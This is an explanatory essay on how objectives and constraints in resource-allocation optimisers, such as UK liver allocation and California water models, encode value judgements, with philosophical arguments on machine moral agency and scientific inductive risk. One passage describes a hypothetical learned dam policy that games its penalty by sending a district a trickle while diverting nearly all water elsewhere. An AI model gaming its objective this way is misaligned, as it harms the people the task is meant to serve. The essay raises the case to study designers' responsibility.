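# Moral choice in automated resource allocation, and how objectives encode values

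## What an optimiser is given and what it computes

Automated resource allocation is the use of computer programs to determine who gets a scarce good, or how much each claimant gets. In the United Kingdom, about half of the livers from deceased donors go through a national scheme. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that a program scores the adults on the waiting list afresh for each liver, which is offered first to a few high-priority groups and then to the person with the highest score. From January to May, California's state water department uses an optimisation model to determine allocations from the State Water Project, its network of reservoirs and canals. *CalSim Allocation Module (CAM) Implementation in CalSim 3* (FitzHugh, 2024) describes the model.

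These programs only multiply, add and compare numbers. Yet one patient gets a call from the hospital, and another, who may die waiting, does not. When the liver scheme began in 2018, the British Liver Trust's *New system for allocating livers for transplant is now live* presented it as "a more objective way of matching organs to patients". So where is the moral choice, if there is one?

A good place to look is in what people hand to the program before it starts. An optimiser is a program that searches the permitted options for the one that scores best on a stated objective. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, write the problem in its standard form:

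> maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0

Here x is a list of numbers describing one option, such as how much water each district gets. The objective f is the formula that scores each option. The constraints g and h are conditions that every permitted option must meet, whatever its score. People fix all of this in advance, along with the data and measures behind the numbers, and together these make up the specification. The liver scheme is a very simple case. The options are the patients on the list, the objective is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the search finds the patient with the highest score.

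### A reservoir and two districts

Suppose a reservoir holds 100 units of water, and two districts, A and B, want it. Each unit of water yields 3 units of benefit in A and 1 in B. The river below the dam may also need some.

The water that goes to district A is a, the water that goes to district B is b, and what stays in the river is r. The constraints are that a + b + r = 100 and that none of the three is negative. The objective is the total benefit to the two districts, 3a + b.

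An even split gives A and B 50 units each and leaves none for the river. A's benefit is 150 and B's is 50, so the score is 200. Moving one unit from B to A lowers B's benefit by 1 and raises A's by 3, so the score rises to 202. Each further unit moved also adds 2, so the score keeps rising until B has nothing left. Water in the river adds nothing to 3a + b, so moving a unit from there to A raises the score by 3. The best option is therefore a = 100, with a benefit of 300 in A and 0 in B. Comparing the corners of the permitted region gives the same answer faster. When the objective and the constraints are all linear, as here, some corner always reaches the best score, and this region has only three corners: everything to A (300), everything to B (100) or everything to the river (0).

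The arithmetic shows only that A gets all the water if these are the yields and the total is all that counts. The calculation does not include how many people live in B, whether they have another source, or whether they hold an old right to the water, though somebody could have added any of this.

The river's share of zero is an even plainer case, because the objective has no term for the river and no constraint protects it. A modeller could add either one. *A Multiobjective Water Allocation Model for Economic Efficiency and Environmental Sustainability* (2026) reports a real irrigation study that runs one model to maximise net benefit, another to minimise the shortfall in the river's environmental flow, and a third to trace the compromises between them.

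Some constraints describe physical facts and others express values, but they look alike in the formula. The reservoir physically cannot release more water than it holds. A minimum flow for the river is a limit that somebody thinks right or that a law demands, and Laufer and colleagues call such conditions values-driven constraints.

### Weights

The objective 3a + b counts a unit of benefit in A the same as a unit of benefit in B. A planner who disagreed could write w₁ × 3a + w₂ × b instead, where w₁ and w₂ are weights, numbers that set how much one district's gain counts against the other's. With a weight of 2 on B, each unit of water there adds 2 to the score instead of 1. Leaving the weights out is the same as setting both to 1. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) likewise argue that when a program maximises an unweighted average over many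 people, that average already reflects a view about how benefits should be spread.

Mathematics is very useful once the weights have been chosen. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) proves that, for any nonnegative weights on different classes of patients, the best allocation policy takes one simple form, with a priority parameter for each class that is proportional to its weight. But because the result holds for all such weights, it doesn't help in choosing them.

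The California Department of Water Resources and the US Bureau of Reclamation built CalSim 3, a planning model of California's two big water projects. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, meeting regulatory requirements carries some of the highest weights in the model, around 5,000, while flood zones carry large negative weights. The department sets these weights using expert opinion, engineering judgement and trial and error.

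Setting the weights is partly a technical job. People have already ranked the uses of water, and the modeller needs numbers that make the program follow that ranking throughout a complicated network. *Unit Penalty Setting for Linear Programming Based Priority Simulation Models* describes this as potentially "a matter of some art and controversy" and gives a method for automating it. The judgement about importance is in the ranking, so a weight of 5,000 need not mean that anyone thinks a regulation 5,000 times as important as something else.

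The department warns that when many local diversions share the same weight, the model may arrive at one of several equally good solutions. Which district gets the water may then depend on how the program works, even though nobody preferred that result.

### Combining people, years and measures

A welfare function is an objective that combines the well-being of many people into one number. The utilitarian objective adds up everyone's well-being with equal weight. If "benefit" in the reservoir case means well-being, the solution above, 300 and 0, is the utilitarian one. The maximin objective makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. *Operational Research* (2023), an encyclopedic survey of the field, traces it to the American philosopher John Rawls. Maximin gives a different best answer for the reservoir, as the mathematics of the case will show. Applying it there also requires deciding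 whether "worst-off" refers to the poorer district or the poorest person in either district.

Adding benefits together presupposes that a unit of benefit to one person is the same size as a unit to another. This assumption is harmless when measuring tonnes of wheat but strong when applied to people's lives. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025) makes the choice of objective depend on which comparisons between people a designer can defend. In its irrigation example, where nobody can compare one farmer's benefit with another's, it recommends multiplying the benefits instead of adding them. This lends support to the common rule of sharing water in proportion to water rights.

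An option is Pareto-efficient when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Giving everything to district A is efficient, because B can gain only if A loses. Giving everything to B is also efficient, and so is an even split. The test rules out waste, such as spilling ten units that either district could have used and the river did not need, but it does not rank the efficient options. Rosenfeld and Xu therefore treat reaching an efficient option and choosing among the efficient ones as separate tasks, and they write that the second requires value judgements.

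Many allocations also extend over time. If the reservoir could hold water back for next year, the objective would need a way to compare a benefit now with a benefit later. Discounting means counting future gains and losses for less than present ones, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which their weight falls. At a rate r, a benefit of size V that arrives in t years counts today as V / (1 + r)ᵗ. A benefit of 100 in fifty years counts as about 23 at a rate of 3 per cent and about 61 at 1 per cent. A single rate can combine several reasons for discounting. Some rest on forecasts, since people in the future may be richer, so that the same gain means less to them, or some disaster may prevent the gain from arriving at all. Another is a simple preference for sooner over later, which many philosophers reject as unfair to people born later.

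The numbers an optimiser is given may be proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the thing that matters. The "three units of benefit" in district A might be crop revenue, which would leave out household gardens. The liver scheme aims to find the patients who would gain the most extra days of life. According to the British Liver Trust, its program computes only the difference between a patient's predicted chances of being alive in five years with the transplant and without it, so life gained after the fifth year is not counted. A proxy can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Laufer and colleagues cite a program, applied to 200 million Americans a year, that predicted health costs as a proxy for health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, and the program recommended fewer of them for help.

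### Four questions about one allocation

The puzzle about arithmetic packs together several questions that have different answers and need different evidence.

1. Does the outcome matter morally?
2. Does the specification contain value judgements?
3. Is the system a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does?
4. Which people or organisations are responsible?

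Even if a program only does arithmetic and is not a moral agent, the people who specified it may still have made a moral choice. A pocket calculator is not a moral agent either, but a person can use one to carry out an unjust plan.

Whether the outcome matters depends on what happens to people. If District B goes dry, that is bad for its residents whether a program, a committee or a drought caused it. In December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, moved children up the queue for adult donor hearts. Urgently ill children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgent adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Doctors and families objected to the waiting and to the rule behind it, and their objection would have been just as strong if the rule had been part of an optimiser.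 Records of systems in use can show who gains and who loses, but judging a loss wrong or unfair also requires a moral argument.

The most direct evidence of value judgements in the specification comes from mathematics and from simulations that change only the objective and keep the facts fixed. If the best option changes, the facts alone did not determine it. These methods cannot establish which objective to adopt. Case histories and policy documents show what people chose and rejected. The liver scheme's designers weighed three goals: putting the sickest first, getting the most life out of each organ, and giving it to whoever gains most from the transplant. The British Liver Trust notes that these "would each pick a different person". NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that a working group set up in November 2013 was instructed to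 seek few deaths on the waiting list and long survival from the date of registration, and that a year later it recommended the third goal, benefit.

The reservoir calculation has almost no bearing on moral agency, because a clerk, who is a moral agent, would reach the same 300 and 0 by hand. The evidence on moral agency is mostly philosophical argument about what agency requires. Experiments can show whom people blame for a computed decision, or how a language model divides goods when asked, but interpreting those findings requires a theory of agency.

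Judging who is responsible for a model's effects requires evidence from outside the model. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so selects a factory with dangerous working conditions. The formula is the same whether the designers never thought about the workers or left them out on purpose, so telling carelessness from malice requires further evidence about the people involved. For liver allocation, the policy document provides some of that evidence. NHS Blood and Transplant's Liver Advisory Group wrote the policy, another group inside the organisation approves it and reviews it every year, and an operations team makes the offers. The treating surgeon is responsible for deciding whether to accept the organ. This list does not include the analysts who build such models, but one of the five ethical rules in Wenstøp's *On Operations Research,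 Ethics and Value Conflicts* is that analysts should not regard themselves as detached from the decisions that result.

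## Arguments over whether the system itself makes a moral choice

Since the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether a computer that decides a question of human welfare makes a moral choice or only carries one out. Most had medical programs, weapons or robots in mind. Their arguments apply equally to the reservoir program, which gave all 100 units of water to district A and none to district B. That program is simple enough to show what each argument requires.

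### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in the 1960s. He was startled by how readily people confided in it, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about the limits that people should set on computers. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, he distinguished deciding, a computation that someone can program, from choosing, which comes from judgement. In his view, judgement can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. He allowed that computers might sometimes reach correct verdicts in law or psychiatry, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, a study of his work).

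Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing fits the reservoir well. The program cannot compare crops in A with drinking water in B until somebody has expressed both as benefit and given them weights of 3 and 1. On Weizenbaum's account, the program decides, and any choosing happened earlier, when a person settled on 3a + b. The modeller may also have left the river out without thinking about it, in which case nobody chose to exclude it.

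James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that Weizenbaum was wrong to rule computers out. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make*, separates two senses of making a decision. The narrow sense is arriving at a course of action, as when someone picks a card during a trick. The broad sense includes investigating and weighing the options. His example of the second is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it gained experience, until it beat a human champion. Moor argues that the program could make decisions even though it used a formula, because a human player could use the same formula, only more slowly. He adds that decisions do not require consciousness, because drivers in heavy traffic make complex decisions while thinking about something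 else.

Moor also found Weizenbaum's word "bases" unclear. It could mean a computer's internal workings or the justification it can offer for a decision, and Moor argued that Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either one. A computer may be good at recommending treatment for infections even though it can't catch them. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, recommended such treatment using more than 200 rules and could display the ones behind its advice. In a preliminary test, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

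By Moor's standard the reservoir program does make a decision, since it compares the permitted options and selects one based on its score. But he argues that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because people judge every other decision by those. So both men would leave the choice of 3a + b to people. They differ over what may happen next. Moor would let a competent program act on that choice, and in some cases would stop people from overriding it. For example, he thinks there would be a good moral argument for not letting humans take back the wheel if computers drove far more safely and accidents soared whenever humans took over.

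Moor expected his limit to have little downside, because people rarely change their basic goals. This argument is less convincing for allocation, because somebody has to set priorities among goals in every new model, such as how much a farm's gain counts against a river's, or one patient's against another's.

### Intentions, reasons and feelings

A system can make decisions in Moor's sense without being a moral agent. Moor wrote that computers cause outcomes without being morally or legally responsible for them, at least as long as they are not persons. Several philosophers have tried to identify what such systems lack that moral agents have.

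Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, starts from the standard philosophical account of action. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, gives it five conditions:

1. An agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
3. The agent's internal states cause the outward behaviour.
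4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can harm or help.

If the reservoir program is connected to the dam's gates, it meets the last four conditions fairly easily. A change inside the computer opens a gate, water flows to A, and people in B go short. The program fails the first condition because it has no beliefs about B, no desire to favour A and no intention. Johnson puts most weight on intention, which she thinks comes from the agent's freedom. In her example, John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not, because only John forms the intention to shoot.

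This appeal to freedom is the weakest part of the argument. Many philosophers hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes fully determine what they do. On that view, some further difference between John's mind and Jack's explains the shooting. Johnson also grants that we can't know whether the unpredictability of a learning computer resembles human freedom. That would support suspending judgement about such computers, yet she concludes that they can never be moral agents. The reservoir program fails her test either way, since it has no beliefs or desires on which to base an intention.

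Johnson also rejects the idea that computers are morally neutral. Somebody built the reservoir program to respond to yields in a particular way. If B's yield rose from 1 to 4 next year, the program would send everything to B without anyone stepping in. A landmine that kills a child long after a war is similar. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities and wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together. Brey (2014) takes a similar middle position and uses the term "moral factors" for components of a network that have moral implications.

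Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser addressed this question in a 2015 argument against autonomous weapons. Their first objection, which the critical commentary *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) calls the anti-codifiability objection, is that no set of rules, however long, can replace moral judgement. If so, a machine that only follows rules will sometimes go wrong. Their second objection is that even a weapon whose moral decisions were as good as a human's could not act for the right reasons, so deploying it would be wrong. They compare such a weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who is not moved by moral reasons. They accept, however, that a large enough moral advantage over human soldiers could outweigh this objection. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper written against their view, sets out this second argument. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation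 in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) extends the discussion beyond war to decisions about how to distribute benefits and burdens.

Suppose a planner adds a constraint to the reservoir problem that B must get at least 30 units. The program then gives B 30 and A 70. A conscientious official might do the same because people in B need to drink, but in the program the constraint only removes some options from the search. If the planner had typed "at most 30" by mistake, the program would have given B nothing and could not have detected the error.

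A defender of automated allocation can reply that we don't always want an allocation to respond to reasons. A lottery responds to none, yet people sometimes consider it the fairest way to award something that can't be divided. The people who set it up have reasons for using it, and that seems to be enough. This is a good defence of using an optimiser, but anyone who makes it concedes that the optimiser itself does not act for reasons.

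Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that the missing ingredient is feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines one that gives to charity, insults people and betrays them just as humans do, but never feels pain, empathy or guilt. She argues that it would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it in the way that matters. Her argument has four premises:

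1. A moral agent must be able to answer to others for what it does, which means recognising their moral claims and responding to them as reasons.
2. Responding to those claims requires understanding what it is to harm someone.
3. Only a being that has felt pain or pleasure can understand this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.

Véliz, following the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, adds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. On this view, the values of an AI without feelings are at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. The weights w₁ and w₂ in the reservoir's objective fit this description.

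### Does the sentience condition ask too much?

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Véliz does not require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She also does not think that feeling is enough for full moral agency. She doubts that psychopaths are full moral agents because, although they feel pain, they lack guilt and sympathy and do not respond to moral reasons as such.

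The example of psychopaths can also count against her view. It may show that what matters is the ability to respond to moral reasons, and that feeling matters only because humans acquire that ability through it. A robot might acquire it in another way. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) suggests that a robot could infer human needs from a theory of those needs and their outward signs, instead of relying on empathy.

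A machine with no feelings might work out that an allocation would leave B without drinking water, refuse to carry it out, explain why, and later change its view when someone gave it a better argument. Véliz would still call it a zombie. Someone who considered it a moral agent could agree with her about everything the machine did and about its lack of feeling, but disagree about what moral understanding is. Further observation of the machine would not settle that disagreement.

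Organisations pose a more familiar difficulty for Véliz's condition that a moral agent must be able to feel. People hold NHS Blood and Transplant responsible for its liver policy, although an organisation feels no pain. Véliz could reply that an organisation deliberates through people who do. This is reasonable, but it loosens the condition, because the agent itself no longer has to feel.

Some philosophers, known as functionalists, think that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. Véliz's main answer is the practical concern that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame and become reckless. This is a good reason to be careful with the term, but it does not show that the functionalists are mistaken. Calling an algorithm a moral agent also need not excuse the people behind it. An employer who orders something wrong is still to blame,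 even though the employee is a moral agent too.

Judging the reservoir program does not require resolving any of this. Véliz also points out that algorithms cannot assess the objectives people give them and change their behaviour as a result. The program lacks this ability, which is a weaker requirement than sentience. If somebody rewrote the objective to minimise the benefit to B, the program would compute the answer in the same way.

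### Agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders sought a definition of moral agency that did not depend on mental states. They require an agent to have three properties. It is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change its state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features an observer chooses to consider. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

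The reservoir program is interactive, because new yields lead to a new allocation. Whether it is autonomous depends on the level at which it is viewed. It may seem to change by itself to a farmer who sees only a new announcement each month, but its designer knows that a clock starts it. It is not adaptable at the designer's level, because only a person can change the rule 3a + b. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a response to Floridi and Sanders, uses the same contrast between the user's view and the designer's. It concludes that an artificial agent whose controlling table cannot be modified is not a moral agent, and that the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

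If the program did qualify, and the threshold was a minimum of 20 units for B, an allocation of 100 and 0 would make the program evil. "Evil" might be a useful label for systems that need repair, and people could apply it before working out who was at fault. But somebody has to choose the figure of 20, so the label depends on a human value judgement, just as the objective does.

Véliz objects that tornadoes also have this kind of autonomy, since they carry on without human help. Floridi and Sanders can answer that a tornado does not adapt its rules. Véliz also objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means identifying it as something we can hold responsible. This second dispute is partly about the meaning of "moral agent", because Floridi and Sanders say that their moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. If a moral agent must act for moral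 reasons and be able to bear responsibility, then meeting their criteria is not enough to be one.

Moor's typology, which he first published in 2006, makes it easier to avoid the dispute over the word, because it gives different names to different degrees of ethical involvement:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a watch counts if it helps its owner arrive on time.
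- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine that must pay out the right amount is an example.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in many kinds of situation, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles.
- A full ethical agent can do the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

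With the objective 3a + b, the reservoir program is an ethical impact agent. Adding a minimum supply for B as a constraint makes it an implicit ethical agent as well. A program with a utilitarian objective could be called an explicit ethical agent because it calculates with an ethical principle, but it cannot interpret the principle or recognise when it gives a terrible answer. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, accepts that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

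Moor thinks that explicit ethical agents could be very useful without being full ethical agents. His main example is an allocation problem. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, people distributed relief badly, and a future robot might decide whom to help first more competently and with less bias. He compares the robot's lack of consciousness to that of a chess computer, which plays well without any awareness of the game. But the rules of chess define what counts as winning. Moor's 1979 paper distinguished decisions with clear standards, such as betting on a horse, from decisions with fuzzy ones, and hurricane relief is the fuzzy kind. Even if the robot were excellent at sending supplies where its objective directed them, people could still disagree about whether the objective should favour the most injured or those whom help is most likely to save.

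Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent*, holds that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. Among other things, it must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, and we must be able to explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm. The reservoir program fails the second of these requirements because its formula and data explain everything it does.

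### A solver, a learned policy and a language model

The reservoir program is a solver that uses a complete formula supplied by people. Any correct solver given that formula will produce the same allocation, unless several options tie for the best score.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A learned policy, by contrast, is developed by a program that tries actions, usually in a simulation, and keeps the changes that raise a score. Suppose engineers train one to operate the dam every day, scoring it on total benefit with a penalty for each day on which B's taps run completely dry. After many simulated years, the policy sends B a trickle every day, which none of the engineers foresaw. The taps never run dry, so the penalty never applies, and almost all the water goes to A.

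Learning does not seem to make the policy a moral agent. It did find a means that nobody had specified, and because it changed its own rules during training, it has a better claim than the solver to have been adaptable at that stage, in Floridi and Sanders' sense. The anti-codifiability objection is also weaker here, because nobody wrote the policy as a list of rules. But the engineers supplied the score, and the policy cannot evaluate whether that score is a good one. Johnson considers a program that learns better ways to break into computers and concludes that learning changes nothing essential, since the program learns as people programmed it to. The engineers' responsibility is harder to assess, because they never considered the trickle and so never judged it acceptable.

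A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, can take over part of the specification. Suppose a water manager types, "Share the water fairly between the two districts and keep 20 units in the river." The model writes an objective and constraints, and a solver calculates the allocation. But "fairly" is ambiguous. If the objective is equal water, each district gets 40 units, which gives benefits of 120 in A and 40 in B. If the objective is equal benefits, A gets 20 units and B gets 60, for a benefit of 60 each. The manager specified neither, so the model's interpretation of "fairly" determines whether A gets 40 units or 20.

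This is much closer to what Weizenbaum meant by choosing, and it is the kind of decision Moor wanted to keep from computers. It is also hard to avoid once people give machines broad tasks in ordinary words. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines cannot be both generally intelligent and good unless they make their own moral judgements. A model can avoid some of these judgements by asking the manager what "fairly" means. But many requests contain several such words, and deciding which ones to ask about also takes some judgement.

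In 2009 Moor considered even a sophisticated explicit ethical agent futuristic. In this narrow task, a current language model can do much of what he described. It can point out that "fairly" is ambiguous, give the case for each reading and revise the formula when the manager objects. Moor proposed to judge such systems mainly by the justifications they give. The manager can check that reasoning herself, so this works well for judging whether a formula is defensible. But the model's explanation may not describe the process that produced the formula, so it is a less reliable guide to whether the model acted for those reasons.

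Language models also complicate one of Véliz's arguments. She wrote in 2021 that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. Yet if the manager adds that B has no other source of water, a language model may well rewrite the problem to protect B. In Véliz's example of a robot that carries someone's groceries, the person's struggle is an instruction for the robot and not a reason, because nothing matters to the robot. She could say the same of the manager's sentence. But it is harder than it was with the solver to tell from behaviour whether the system is responding to a reason or following an instruction. A model trained on what people write will tend to produce the responses of someone who cares about B, whether or not anything matters to it. Its fluent replies are therefore weak evidence on either side, and the argument that it is not a moral agent depends much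 more on the disputed premise about feeling.

### Who answers for the result

If none of these systems is responsible, perhaps nobody is. Weizenbaum already feared in 1972 that no human would any longer be responsible for what a machine said, and that people would then have no basis for challenging it. The best-known version of the argument is in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which observes that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that neither can, in principle, predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

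The solver leaves no such gap. Its designers may not foresee the solution to a large problem, but they wrote the rule that produces it and can run the solver to check the result before anyone opens a gate.

The learned policy is the sort of case Matthias had in mind. The usual reply is that he asks for too much foresight. The engineers could not predict the trickle, but they could predict that training might produce a policy that got around the penalty, and they could have checked how much water B received over a whole year. A person who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even without knowing whom it would bite. Johnson similarly argues that designers and users who do not know what a learning program will do are taking a risk with other people's interests and should be careful about what they release. Véliz likewise places responsibility on the people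 who design, program, commission, implement and supervise an algorithm.

This reply does not cover every case. Engineers might test a policy thoroughly, consult the people of B and still cause a harm that no reasonable person would have anticipated. Blaming them for recklessness would be unfair. But responsibility can also mean having to explain the harm, compensate the victims and make sure that it does not happen again. The agency that runs the dam can owe B all of this even if nobody is to blame, much as the maker of a medicine may have to compensate patients for a side effect that nobody could have foreseen.

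Responsibility is hard to assign in the language model case because several people each contributed a little. The model's developer may never have heard of District B, the manager typed one vague word, and the agency may have bought the software to save time. Still, the developer knew that the model would turn vague words into precise formulas, and the manager could have asked which meaning of "fairly" it had used. She could also have read the formula before running it, since it is only a few lines long, whereas engineers could not do the same with the thousands of numbers inside a learned policy. If the agency sends such formulas to a solver without human review, it is responsible for that decision.

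Moor imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer has only worked out which employees have the least seniority. He thought people who hand a decision to a computer have a continuing duty to ask what evidence shows that it is competent, and why using it is better than leaving the decision to a person. A manager who tells B's residents that the computer worked out the fair share should answer both questions for them and explain which meaning of "fair" it used.

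## Arguments over whether an optimisation can be free of values

The manager who tells District B that a computer worked out its fair share claims too much. She could say more carefully that the program found the allocation with the highest total benefit, and that the water agency chose total benefit as the aim. On this view, an optimiser only shows how to achieve a given aim, so any values belong to the user who supplies the aim and not to the optimisation itself. A resident of B who finds the aim outrageous can still check the arithmetic and agree that, with yields of 3 and 1, sending all 100 units to A gives the highest total. A user could also give the same program the opposite aim.

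Economists have long defended a similar division of labour in their own subject. The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* that economists should take people's valuations as given and work out what follows from them, leaving to ethics the question of what people ought to want. He wrote that the ends "may be noble or they may be base" (quoted by the economics blogger DBx, 2023, in *Quotation of the Day*).

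Robbins applied this strictly. Many of his colleagues held that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor raises total satisfaction, provided production does not suffer, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. Robbins replied that neither observation nor introspection can verify such a comparison between two people's satisfactions. By his standard, an analyst who adds A's benefit to B's cannot present the sum as a scientific measure of well-being. The user has to decide that a unit counts the same in both districts. This fits the neutrality argument, but the user must then specify much more than "the most benefit".

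*Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) objects that the analysis of means and ends is less neutral than it looks. An economist who ignores people's ends and concentrates on keeping costs down implicitly recommends another end, maximising wealth. The article grants that the method does not inherently lead to this. An optimiser can minimise thirst as easily as cost, so the objection is to a habit that users could change.

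A bigger difficulty is that the advice depends on several conditions the user may never have seen. The agency asked for the most benefit, but somebody else decided that benefit meant crops, that only two districts counted and that there would be 100 units to share.

### How sure is sure enough

The 100 units are an estimate, because in January nobody knows how much water will reach the reservoir by summer. Suppose forecasters see a 90 per cent chance of at least 80 units and a 50 per cent chance of at least 100. The modeller must enter a single number in the constraint. If she enters 100 and the rain fails, farmers lose crops they have already planted, but if she enters 80 and the rain comes, good land lies idle. Choosing the number therefore requires a view about which mistake would be worse, even though the number looks like a physical fact.

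Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The classic argument from it comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
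4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

In Rudner's example, we want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Conventions can hide decisions about how sure to be. When a drug has no effect, a test at the usual 5 per cent level will still indicate an effect about one time in twenty, and somebody has to judge that error rate acceptable.

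Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. Suppose a scientist tests whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A physician wants to use the batch on children, and a vet wants to use it on pet monkeys. The hypothesis is the same for both, but a mistake would be far worse for the children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist instead give both the probability that the hypothesis is true and let each decide.

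If p is the probability that the batch is safe, using it makes sense when

> p × (benefit if safe) > (1 − p) × (harm if unsafe)

With a 0.99 probability of benefit and a 0.01 probability of harm, the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm as long as the harm is less than 99 times the benefit. A vet who puts the harm at 50 times the benefit would go ahead, and a physician who puts it at 1,000 times would not. They agree about the facts, and the scientist only had to supply the probability, without placing a value on a child or a monkey.

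Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.99 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also acknowledged that his view looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

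Jeffrey's advice works quite well for the reservoir, because the forecasters can give the manager both percentages and let her choose the number. But his reason for keeping the roles apart is weaker here, because it depends on one hypothesis having many uses. He accepts that in factory quality control the context often shows what action is intended. A modeller who builds a constraint for one dam likewise knows what people will do with her number and whom an error would hurt.

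In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) gives two answers to Jeffrey. The first is that people treat scientists as authorities and act on what they say, so scientists share the ordinary duty to consider the foreseeable results of being wrong. The second is that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report.

Her main example concerns dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats exposed to dioxins, which became central to regulation. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry sponsored the third count, in 1990, by a panel of seven pathologists. They could not agree on many slides, so they decided those by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after that count.

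Calling every borderline growth harmless tends to make dioxins look safer than they are, which may harm the public, while calling every one cancerous tends to make dioxins look more dangerous than they are, and industry may pay for needless rules. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but most of the borderline cases were at the two higher doses, where other liver damage revealed the dose.

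A defender of Jeffrey could ask for the results under both ways of counting. This works for one disputed choice, but ten such choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of the study, and somebody has to select the few that a regulator will read. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument had flaws, but uses pragmatic grounds to reach Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

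Douglas insists that values are never evidence for a hypothesis, though they help determine how much evidence to demand. In the reservoir case, the damage a shortage would do to farmers is a good reason to want stronger evidence before planning for 100 units, but it doesn't make rain any more or less likely.

### Programs that learn from cases

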